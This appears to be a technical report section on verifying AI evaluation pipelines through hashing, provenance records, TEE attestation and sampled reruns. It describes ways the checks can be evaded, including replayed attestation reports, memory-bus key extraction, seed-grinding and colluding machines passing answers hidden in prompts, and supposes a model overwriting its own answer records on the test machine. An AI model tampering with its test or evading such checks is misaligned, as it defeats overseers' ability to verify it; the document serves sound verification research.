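Guessing the short text behind a plain hash takes little time. *snaproot* (2026), which describes a system for registering file hashes on a blockchain, reports that hashing a one-kilobyte file takes 0.081 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a computer can test a million guesses at a prompt in 81 seconds.

This matters in the pipeline that Cankaya and colleagues assume, where the Verifier receives hashes of the data that enter and leave a data centre. If those were plain hashes of single prompts, the Verifier could find out, without issuing a challenge, whether a customer had asked a particular question. It could also see when two customers had sent the same text, since the hashes would be identical.

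The long random number that A adds to prevent such guessing is called a **salt**. The record contains H(r ‖ x), the hash of the salt r followed by the prompt x, instead of H(x), the hash of the prompt alone. With a 128-bit salt, someone who has guessed the prompt correctly would still have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts, or about 3 × 10³⁸, to confirm the guess. The developer has to store r with the prompt, because without r it cannot prove what the prompt was.

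Every item needs its own salt. If A used the same salt for the whole log, the first challenge would reveal it, and the Verifier could then test guesses about everything else. Merkle proofs also contain hashes of neighbouring items. For example, the proof for answer 3 includes the hash of answer 4. If answer 4 is an unsalted multiple-choice answer with four options, the Verifier can find it in at most four guesses.

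The weights of an unpublished model need no salt because nobody can guess them. A plain hash is also more useful here, since machines can compare it across many runs.

### Hashing very large models

Hashing a question takes almost no time, but B also has to hash M's weights. *snaproot* reached about 0.8 gigabytes a second with SHA-256, and the time grew in proportion to file size up to 500 megabytes. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 21 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives similar estimates of several minutes for 100 gigabytes and tens of minutes for models close to a terabyte.

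Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. They instead hash the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. The usual way of hashing a file can't make full use of a GPU, because each block has to wait for the result of the one before. They use a Merkle tree, which lets the GPU hash thousands of blocks at once. Their fastest tree design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 than for other hash functions, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

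If a one-terabyte model could be hashed even 11 times faster, the 21 minutes would shrink to about two. This is an extrapolation, since the GPU in the experiment had 48 gigabytes of memory and a terabyte would fill 21 such GPUs. Either time is tolerable for a single test, because B hashes the weights only once per run. The time becomes a problem for a company with many models. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours. At the speed *snaproot* measured, it would take more than 170 hours.

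The weights can also change between being checked and being used. If B hashes them in main memory and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection can change them in transit, as Spoczynski and Melara point out. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this by hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory, but they assume that the user runs the hashing software honestly. A dishonest owner of B could report the expected hash and run other weights, so B also needs evidence from its hardware about the software it loaded (attestation).

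Gan and Ghodsi's method can also hash each layer of a model separately. If the developer has retrained only the last few layers, the Verifier can confirm that the others are unchanged. The method cannot measure how much the retrained layers have changed, and a developer could defeat the comparison by altering one weight in every layer.

### Who may sign for which step

Someone must supply B's list of keys and the rules for what each stage may receive and produce. in-toto, an open-source framework for software supply chains, puts both in a file called the layout, which the project owner signs. The layout lists the steps, the public keys of those who may perform each step, and how the output of one step feeds into the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it, called a link. At the end, in-toto's verification program checks that the layout is genuine and has not expired, that an authorised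 party signed each step and used the expected command, and that the files comply with the rules.

In the in-toto *Layout Creation Example*, the verification program unpacks a finished software package, and a rule requires a file inside it to match the file produced by the "update-version" step. A layout for the four machines could similarly require the answers C grades to match those in B's record. The developer and the Verifier should both sign the layout so that neither can change it alone.

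in-toto's library for the Go programming language can handle several signers for one step, and requires them to report the same inputs and outputs. This corresponds to a pair of machines that have to agree. Another feature suits software better than AI tests. in-toto does not tie a link directly to one supply chain, because a project may perform a step once and use the result in several products. In the test with ten sections, this would permit splicing unless the links also contained a run identifier.

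SLSA's provenance format describes work that has already happened, unlike a layout, which sets out the expected steps beforehand. A provenance record lists the inputs, the platform that did the work, an identifier for the run, and the start and finish times. SLSA requires recipients to accept only particular combinations of signer and platform. For example, GitHub can sign for its own build service but not for Google's. Under the same rule, B would reject a stage 1 record signed by D, even if the signature were valid.

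The platform identity in a provenance record stands for all the hardware, software and people that must work faithfully for the record to be correct. If any of them does not, the record may be wrong even though its signature is valid. The list of components that went into the software may also be incomplete, since SLSA requires only a "best effort" to list them, even at Build Level 3. If C's grading program downloaded a word list during the run, the record might omit it.

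*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses signed records as permissions for AI agents. For instance, a program may refuse to export data until it has a signed claim that another program has anonymised the data. Similarly, C could refuse to grade, and D could refuse to release a verdict, without a valid record from the previous stage. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every violation in 174 test cases without a false alarm. However, one of the two researchers works for a security company, and they assume that the code enforcing these refusals runs correctly. A dishonest owner of C could change that code, and D would then have to find the fault through its own check.

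### Alimoğlu's commitment scheme

Alimoğlu's scheme specifies a format for such records. It covers AI pipelines whose stages run on machines with different owners, and it does not rely on the recorder, the machine that runs a stage, to report honestly.

For each stage, the recorder hashes the input x, the output y and the context c, meaning anything else that influenced the result, such as a random seed or the reply of a web service. Its commitment contains these three hashes, the recorder's identity and the following values:

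- an execution identifier, H(w ‖ i ‖ H(x)), where w stands for the run of the whole pipeline and i for the position of the stage;
- a link to the recorder's previous commitment;
- a policy hash, H(metric ‖ τ ‖ env ‖ Δ), which fixes how a later rerun will be compared with the original, how large a difference τ is acceptable, which software environment to use, and for how long Δ the recorder must keep the data.

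The recorder sends the commitment to a program on a public blockchain, which enforces three rules. Sequence numbers must rise, a recorder can commit only once under each execution identifier, and every commitment must follow the recorder's latest one. When Alimoğlu tried this on a blockchain test network, the program rejected a commitment that arrived out of order and a conflicting claim about the same execution, despite that claim's higher sequence number. Recording a stage took 11 to 18 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain to confirm it.

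The hashes have no salt, so anyone who can guess a short prompt can check the guess against the public blockchain. If salts were added, someone other than the recorder would have to choose them. The execution identifier depends on the hash of the input, so a recorder that chose its own salts could give one execution several identifiers and commit to it several times.

Alimoğlu names two premises that the scheme assumes but does not enforce. One is that the recorder fixed the policy before the output existed. The blockchain receives the policy hash and the output hash together, so it cannot show which came first. A recorder could look at the output, set the policy's tolerance to suit it, and then commit to both.

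The other premise is that the execution identifier matches the actual job. The recorder fills in w and i itself, so it can present one run as two. Two recorders can also make conflicting claims about the same job. Even an honest recorder can't record a second attempt at the same input, because the second attempt gets the same identifier as the first and the blockchain rejects it.

### Telling two parties different things

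Suppose two governments monitor the developer, and whoever controls A signs one log of run 417 for the first government and a different log for the second. Each government sees a valid signature, and they can prove the deception only by comparing the two signed records.

A **transparency log** makes this comparison routine. It is a list of signed statements that anyone with access can read and that the operator can only add to. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe such logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. They developed the standard for software, but the logs can also hold statements about other products. In an earlier draft, Birkholz and colleagues compare registering a statement to having it notarised. The operator checks the signature, adds the statement to the log and issues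 a receipt with a Merkle proof that the log contains the statement. In the standard's example, the log has eight entries and the proof has three hashes. Anyone can check a receipt without contacting the log, and if a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, its signer can register a hash instead.

If both governments accept only records with a receipt, both versions of run 417 must be in the log, and either government can find them there. The operator might try to show each government a different log, but the IETF standard requires that all readers see the same entries in the same order. Readers can test this by exchanging the latest signed root each has received from the operator. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator keeps two versions of the log.

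A log cannot reveal a statement that was never submitted to it. In one of Alimoğlu's tests, an offline recorder signed two conflicting commitments and later submitted only one to the blockchain, which contained no evidence of the other. He suggests that independent witnesses countersign each recorder's latest commitment and share what they have signed with one another. One honest witness that the others can reach would then be enough to reveal the hidden commitment.

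### What a ticket signed beforehand would fix

A complete record with a valid signature can still be false. If an intruder takes over A and makes it record invented answers, every hash will match and the log will preserve the false record. B's rerun may expose them, but in Alimoğlu's experiments most invented answers to the right question passed a rerun check with a fixed tolerance.

A chain of records also cannot show work that nobody recorded, such as failed runs on a machine without a logger.

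Alimoğlu writes that enforcing his two premises would require the job's requester or dispatcher to sign a commitment beforehand, but he does not define one. In the example, the Verifier could sign a ticket with the run identifier, hashes of the questions, the grading program and the pass mark, the tolerance for the rerun, the keys of the machines that may take part, a nonce and a deadline. A would then include the ticket's hash in its record.

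The developer could no longer lower the pass mark after seeing M's answers, because only the Verifier can sign a new ticket. It also could not present one run as two, because the Verifier assigns the identifiers. An attempt number on the ticket would distinguish an honest retry from a duplicate. The Verifier would also know how many results to expect, and could ask why if a ticket's deadline passed without a record.

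The developer could still practise the test privately before asking for a ticket. A model's answers often vary because the program chooses words partly at random, starting from a number called the seed, so a developer that knew the questions could try thousands of seeds until it found one with which M passes. The Verifier can prevent this by deriving the seed from the nonce and keeping the questions secret until it issues the ticket. The developer might still run the test privately with the new seed, see M fail, blame a power cut and request another ticket. The Verifier should count abandoned tickets and treat a long series as suspicious.

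Tickets work for tests that the Verifier orders. They are less suitable for a data centre's everyday work, where customers send requests that the Verifier doesn't know about in advance. The Verifier could instead issue one ticket an hour and demand a record for each. This would reveal a missing hourly record, but not a request that bypassed A.

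## How a machine shows what software it is running

A correct hash and a valid signature do not show which program produced a handoff record. If the owner of machine B has replaced the software that reruns the model M, B can return invented answers in a record that passes both checks. Attestation is meant to prevent this. A chip in B uses a key that B's owner cannot read to sign a statement of which software B loaded. Other machines check the statement before they send B a secret or accept its results.

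The chip usually also provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave. On current servers this is often a confidential virtual machine, which runs a complete operating system and its applications without letting the server's owner see inside. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

### From power-on to the decryption key

Suppose M's weights are on B in encrypted form, and the developer will release the decryption key only if B runs the agreed software.

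B measures its software as it loads. Each component hashes the next one before starting it, so the firmware hashes the operating system and the operating system hashes the program that will run M. The chip adds each hash to a register by a fixed rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If B's owner starts a modified operating system, the register will hold a different value, and loading the correct operating system afterwards won't restore the expected one.

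The chip then needs a key to sign this hash. *Double Blind Evals* describes how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the certificate, a signature would show only that some key had signed the hash.

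The developer's key server now sends B a nonce. B's chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a public key that B created when it started. The key server checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the expected values. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key with B's public key and sends it. B can then decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

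The report has to include B's public key because B could otherwise present the report of another, honest machine as its own. With the key included, only the machine that made the report can read the reply. Gloria Z also warns that if a machine loads weights or user data before anyone has checked its report, it holds those secrets while nobody outside has confirmed that it is safe.

### Who judges the report

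RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, separates five roles. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) summarises them.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | Machine B |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's key | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever publishes the hashes of the agreed software |
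| Verifier | Judges the evidence | Checking software run by the developer or the national AI safety institute |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer's key server, and machine C |

The verifier in RFC 9334 only judges attestation evidence, so it differs from the Verifier who wants assurance about the developer's work. "Appraiser" is a less confusing name for the RFC's verifier.

B has two relying parties. The developer wants to know that B won't leak the weights, and the Verifier wants to know that B reruns M. Each should therefore run its own appraiser, as in *Double Blind Evals*, where every participant checks the report for itself and does not have to trust another participant's conclusion or a central service.

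The appraisers also need expected values that nobody can secretly change. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) sees a conflict of interest if the agency under audit keeps the list of approved hashes, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep it. If the developer could add hashes to B's list, it could approve a program that invents answers, and B would pass every check while running it.

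### When one attested machine vouches for another

A Verifier that can reach only one machine in a chain can still learn something about the others if that machine's software refuses to work with any machine that fails attestation.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built such a system with two services in separate TEEs. One runs an AI assistant on users' private prompts. Before it sends any user data outside, for example to a search engine, it must record the exact contents and the recipient in a log that the other service keeps. The user checks the assistant's attestation report, then asks the assistant for the log software's expected measurement and the log's public key. The assistant's software connects only to a log that matches both values, so a user who knows what software the assistant runs can trust the log as well.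 The log releases the key to stored conversations only to an assistant that has the right measurement and is connected to the same log.

The public key is necessary because two copies of the log software have identical measurements. Without the key, the provider could have the assistant write to one log and show the user another, and both would pass attestation. In the researchers' tests, all 13,402 outgoing requests had a matching entry in the log. They present this as evidence that their implementation works, not as a formal proof of security.

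With the four machines, C would accept answers only from an attested B, and D would accept grades only from an attested C. The Verifier could then check D and infer the rest. But if an attacker can forge C's report, D will accept invented grades and still pass the Verifier's check. It is safer to check every machine directly where possible. Bicakci lists chaining evidence across several stages, without exposing each stage's secrets, as an open research problem.

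### Which source code a hash stands for

A measurement is a hash that identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. To find that out, someone has to connect the hash to source code that people can read.

A **reproducible build** links the source code to the measurement. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and libraries gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement. The Verifier can rebuild B's software itself or ask somebody it trusts to do so. *Double Blind Evals* notes that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

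Most software doesn't build this way, because the resulting file contains details of the particular build. A common alternative, according to Gloria Z, is to have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions build the software and sign a statement about it. The service becomes part of the **trusted computing base** (TCB), the hardware and software that must all work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

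AMD and Intel do not publish the source code for the lowest layers of the TCB, which are the chips' internal instructions (microcode) and the firmware that handles security, so users have to trust them. *Double Blind Evals* considers this tolerable for two reasons. The signing key depends on the version of these layers, so a machine cannot misreport it. Every customer also gets the same code, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one victim. These arguments are less reassuring about the manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify keys can produce valid reports for any software without having the chip.

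Incomplete measurements are a more ordinary weakness. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised settings that affect the software's behaviour but are not measured. If an unmeasured setting determines which weights B loads, B could run the agreed program with the wrong model.

### Changes after loading

The register records what B loaded and does not change if something in memory changes later. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave has sent out its signed hash. A careful design therefore removes remote access, keyboards, screens and anything else that could alter the software while it runs.

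The paper speculates that attestation could help contain very capable models during a test. If a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the program that runs the test, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. Ordinary attestation does not work this way.

Suppose M finds a bug in the software on B and overwrites the part of memory that records its answers. B hasn't loaded a new component, so nothing extends the register. If the Verifier asks for another report, it gets the old measurement with a fresh nonce and a valid signature. Even a mismatch wouldn't stop B by itself, because somebody would have to request a report, compare the values and shut B down.

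Other measures could achieve part of the paper's goal. Shiina and colleagues' system makes the software's files read-only. A monitoring program could also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals, perhaps with Gan and Ghodsi's fast method. But a program on B can't reliably catch a model that has taken control of B's operating system, because the model could change that program too. Rerunning the same questions on a second B machine would give better evidence. Restarting B before every test would also limit how long a change can last, provided that recipients accept B's start-up key for one run only, because M might have copied it.

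Attestation also does not reveal what else the same hardware is doing. Gloria Z notes that a server can run a second virtual machine beside the attested one, with another model and no monitoring. She roughly calculates that if a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and hides 1 per cent of their work, the hidden work reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Attestation can therefore support a claim that the declared work is accurate, but not that all work has been declared.

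### An appraiser that accepted old reports

The nonce prevents replay only if the appraiser compares the returned nonce with the one it sent. Sokolov found that this check was missing from part of Project Veraison, an open-source appraiser and reference implementation of RFC 9334.

Veraison has separate modules for different kinds of evidence, and Sokolov read the code of five. The modules for three kinds of platform, including AMD's SEV-SNP, compared the nonces. The other two, for TPMs (separate security chips that store keys and measurements), checked only the signature and the measurements. When Sokolov ran one of these, tpm-enacttrust, a report from an earlier session still received the verdict "affirming". He found the same flaw in the other, parsec-tpm, by reading the code. The flaw was easy to overlook because Veraison copied the current session's nonce into its reply, which made it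 look as if the nonce had been checked.

With such an appraiser, B's owner could start B with the agreed software, keep the report, restart B with other software and submit the old report. This might not let the owner steal M's weights. If the key server encrypts the decryption key with the public key in the old report, B can't read it, because B lost the matching private key when it restarted. But C might still accept B's invented answers.

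In Sokolov's repair, the module passes the nonce on and a separate rule compares it with the expected one. With the repair, Veraison accepted a report in the session it was made for and rejected the identical report in a later one. Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM, which makes little difference because the fault was in the appraiser. He told the project about the flaw on 28 June 2026. In July, a maintainer approved a change that passes the nonce on and adds tests for replayed reports, but it does not include Sokolov's comparison rule. Anyone who sets up an appraiser can look for the same fault by sending it an old report.

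### Reading keys from the memory bus

Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that threaten such keys. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Server memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | Protection it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Copies encrypted data | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
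| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Copies encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, and researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the devices used in these attacks cost $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven says its own cost less than 50 euros. According to the Battering RAM website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the device does nothing suspicious at first, but at the flip of a switch it sends protected data to places the attacker controls. Intel says both attacks can expose the keys that sign SGX attestation reports.

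TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for current systems because it works on the newer DDR5 memory and breaks TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* device from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000.

Their attack exploits the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same text, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without reading it. When Intel's software signs something, it prepares a table of intermediate results and uses a few bits of the secret key at a time to choose an entry. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and then watched which one the processor used. Each match gave them a few more bits, and one signing operation was enough to recover the key. They also needed control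 of the operating system to place the table in memory they could observe.

The key came from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, and Chuang and colleagues could use it to sign reports about any software. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at that level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, and ran GPU work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

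The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the researchers extended their work to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix the encryption on existing chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

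For ordinary cloud customers, the manufacturers' position is defensible, because a cloud company can lock its buildings and watch its staff. In AI verification, the developer under suspicion may own the data centre, in which case a report from a server there is weak evidence unless somebody else controls access to the server. Since the attack became public, some blockchain projects that rely on TEEs have started to check that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only individual processors whose location they know. The Verifier could similarly accept reports only from processors that it has seen installed in a room that the developer cannot enter unsupervised. Rival states may have to do without attestation, because neither can rely on the other's chips.

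### Chips from different manufacturers

Bicakci recommends using TEEs from several manufacturers for high-stakes decisions, as Dauterman and colleagues do for distributed systems. Many known flaws affect only one manufacturer's TEEs. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, and TDXdown, a 2024 attack on Intel's TDX. In early 2025, Google found that AMD's chips used an insecure hash to check microcode, which allowed malicious microcode to load.

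How much using different chips helps depends on which machine runs on which chip. Suppose B runs on an Intel processor and C on an AMD one. An attacker who can forge Intel reports can replace B and invent the answers, and one who can forge AMD reports can replace C and invent the grades, so a flaw in either chip is enough to produce a false verdict. The arrangement does protect secrets, because a flaw in AMD's chip won't expose the weights if only B holds them.

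To protect the verdict, the designer should use both kinds of chip at the same stage. If one B machine has an Intel processor and the other has an AMD processor, and their results must match, a flaw in one make is not enough to corrupt the verdict. But the weights are then on both machines, so a flaw in either could expose them. If both machines use the same make of GPU, that manufacturer also remains a common cause of failure.

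TEE.fail extracted keys from both Intel and AMD machines. If the developer houses both B machines, it can put an interposer in each. Using machines from different manufacturers is therefore much more useful if different parties also have custody of them.

### Models too large for one GPU

The tests so far have used one GPU, but the largest models need many. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Shiina and colleagues also used one H100. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold the weights. Each H100 signs its own report with its own key, so B would have to collect and check 13 reports and encrypt the connections between the GPUs. *Double Blind Evals* calls encrypted clusters of many machines the next milestone. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that support for confidential computing is less mature on GPUs than on CPUs.

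It is also uncertain how much a TEE would slow down work at this scale. *Double Blind Evals* gives an overhead of less than 5 per cent, but takes the figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. Shiina and colleagues report 0.44 per cent, which covers only their log entries, because the system they compared theirs with also ran in a TEE. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that work took 25 to 38 per cent longer in a test on Amazon's CPU enclaves. None of these figures shows how much slower a model spread over dozens of GPUs would run.

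### Gemini in Google's own cloud

The August 2026 pilot had two stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered questions inside the enclave, and AVERI's staff graded the answers outside it. The questions came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers. A separate test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

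The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, which had no real secrets to protect, and only five rows of a dataset. According to *Double Blind Evals*, legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

The code was a problem because it may contain trade secrets from both sides. The proposed solution is to let a party black out parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. For Gemini, this would have meant replacing Google's proprietary functions with open-source ones, which the team judged too much work for the project. Some of the code therefore went unchecked, which AVERI accepted.

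The paper acknowledges two more weaknesses. Outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system because private signing keys are among the inputs, although Google publishes the source code and expected measurements. Google's services both sign and verify the attestation report.

The paper's general argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat them. In this pilot, the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from the model owner, which belonged to the same company as the cloud provider. The TEE.fail attack weakens the argument further, because the server used Intel's TDX, which someone with physical access and control of the operating system can defeat without Intel's help. There is no sign that Google tried this, and it would have risked its reputation to see some test questions.

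Some separation remained, because Intel and Nvidia made the chips, OpenMined wrote the software that managed the exchange, and AVERI held its own keys and did its own grading. This is good protection against an accident, such as private questions ending up in a log and later in training data, but much weaker against a deliberate attempt by Google, which controlled the building, part of the code and the check on the attestation. Half of the paper's thirty authors also list Google as an affiliation.

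A stronger version could run in another company's cloud, with evaluators checking the reports directly against Intel's and Nvidia's certificates. They would also need evidence of which weights the enclave received, since a measurement of the serving software doesn't identify the model. Google could publish a hash of the weights it offers to customers, and the enclave could check the weights it received against that hash.

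### A guardrail that ran and missed

Even perfect attestation shows only that a certain program ran. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with guardrails, which are programs that check an AI agent's requests and answers for harmful or false content. A developer may claim to use a guardrail but secretly leave it out. The researchers' system puts the guardrail in an enclave, then loads the developer's private agent and sends all the agent's messages through the guardrail. Each answer can come with a signed report containing the guardrail program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user can check the report in about five milliseconds.

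The system detected every simulated attack, including 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code and 100 attempts to change an answer. Renting a suitable server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable. On a collection of toxic conversations, Llama Guard 3, the model that judged the content, recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it marked as unsafe were harmless. An unsafe answer could therefore easily come with valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. A malicious developer can also look for such answers deliberately. The guardrail has to be open source so that users can recognise its measurement, which means the developer can test harmful answers on a private copy until some pass.

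In the experiment, Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a service that the guardrail program contacted over the internet. The attestation covered the guardrail program but not Llama Guard itself. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services, and warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

The same limits apply to machine C, which grades M's answers. Its attestation can show that the agreed grading program ran on B's output. If that program misses nearly half of the dangerous answers, C will pass those answers and still produce a valid report. If the program sends the answers to another company's model for grading, the Verifier needs separate evidence about that model.

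## Checking a stage by running a sample again elsewhere

Attestation is evidence of which program a machine loaded. A Verifier can also test the result by repeating the computation on another machine and comparing the outputs. This works even if the original machine's attestation report is forged, because the check does not rely on that machine. But repeating all the work of a large data centre would take another large data centre, so the Verifier repeats a random sample.

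Machine B in the example can rerun all 10,000 test questions. Sampling is meant for larger workloads, such as a month of customers' requests or a long training run.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

The developer commits to every record of its work, including the input, output, model and settings. Once the Verifier has all the commitments, it picks records at random and challenges the developer to produce the data behind them. Another machine then checks the data against the commitments, repeats the computation and compares the outputs.

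The selection also has to be unpredictable, which it may not be if the selection rule is public. Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for checking training, reruns the parts of a training run in which the model's weights changed most, so a cheat can work out where a check is likely. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on methods of this kind.

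A client that starts to audit a training run before it has finished also lets the provider see how often it checks and perhaps which parts it prefers (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The provider can then cheat where a check seems less likely. Their paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See*, recommends waiting for the last commitment where possible, and otherwise changing the sampling strategy often.

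A developer that cannot produce the data for a challenged record has to fail the check, because otherwise it could avoid being caught with a false record by claiming to have lost the data. In Alimoğlu's scheme, a challenge returns "unavailable" if the recorder withholds anything needed for the rerun. This happened in all 15 trials in which the recorder withheld something. The scheme cannot distinguish a refusal from a network failure.

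### What 3,200 checks can find

Let p be the share of records that are false. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − p, and k randomly chosen records are all honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a Prover that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records and a Verifier that checks 3,200 of them. The chance that all 3,200 were reported correctly is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the Verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of catching the Prover.

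As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 3,200 checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating that affects a share p of the records, the Verifier needs about 3/p checks, so halving p doubles the number of checks.

| Share of false records | 100 checks | 3,200 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
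| 0.1% | 10% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 27% | 95% |
| One record in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The 96 per cent is the chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, not the chance that a developer with a clean sample is honest. A developer that misreports only 0.01 per cent of a billion records a day produces 100,000 false records a day, and its sample will still usually be clean.

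Sampling can therefore limit how common cheating is, but it is a poor way to find a single serious event. Suppose a data centre handles 10 million requests a day, and one of them gives someone forbidden help with a biological weapon. With 3,200 checks a day, the Verifier has a 0.03 per cent chance of picking that request. Even if this happened every day for a year, the Verifier would have only an 11 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 365 cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular request, it would have to check 95 per cent of all requests.

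If the Verifier knows where a grave violation would have to occur, it can check those records more thoroughly. For example, it could rerun every answer in a safety test and only a sample of everyday traffic. But the developer must not decide which records count as everyday traffic.

The formula also assumes that the records are complete and that every check is perfect. No sample, however large, can include work that the developer never recorded. If a check recognises a false record only with probability d, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − dp)ᵏ. With d at one half, the 96 per cent in the example becomes 80 per cent. A check that wrongly rejects one true record in a hundred will also raise about 32 false alarms in 3,200 checks. The comparison of outputs therefore has to be very reliable, which is the hardest part for AI models.

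### A fast machine that never sees the claimed answer

Rerunning a large model takes AI chips and millions of lines of software. Even if the Verifier owns such a machine, it can't be certain that nobody has broken into it. The Verifier can split the task between this fast machine and a small device simple enough to inspect thoroughly.

1. The small device receives the challenged record and checks it against the commitment.
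2. It sends the fast machine the question, the settings and the hash of the model to use, but keeps back the claimed answer.
3. The fast machine runs the model and returns its own answer.
4. The small device compares the two answers and reports only whether they match.

The fast machine is not given the claimed answer, because a compromised machine could just send it back. Without the answer, it normally has to do the computation to produce a match. The verdict's correctness therefore depends much less on the fast machine being secure, although a compromised one can still cause false mismatches. A compromised machine could also leak the weights, so the fast machine should have no other connection to the outside.

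This protection fails if the developer's cluster and the fast machine collude and have a way to coordinate. They could both run the same wrong model, and their answers would match without any communication. They could also use the question as a channel. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their capture device does not stop hidden messages in customers' prompts, because people can write anything in a prompt. A developer could pose as a customer and send a prompt that contains the false answer in code. The compromised fast machine would decode the answer, return it and pass the comparison.

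The small device can make collusion harder by mixing in questions whose answers the Verifier already has from another source. Jin, Zhang and colleagues mention that volunteer computing projects have used tasks with known answers to reduce errors. Such questions would expose a machine that always runs the wrong model, but not one that cheats only when it finds a hidden message. To make that kind of cheating harder, the Verifier could send the same question to another fast machine from a different supplier, since the developer would then have to control both machines.

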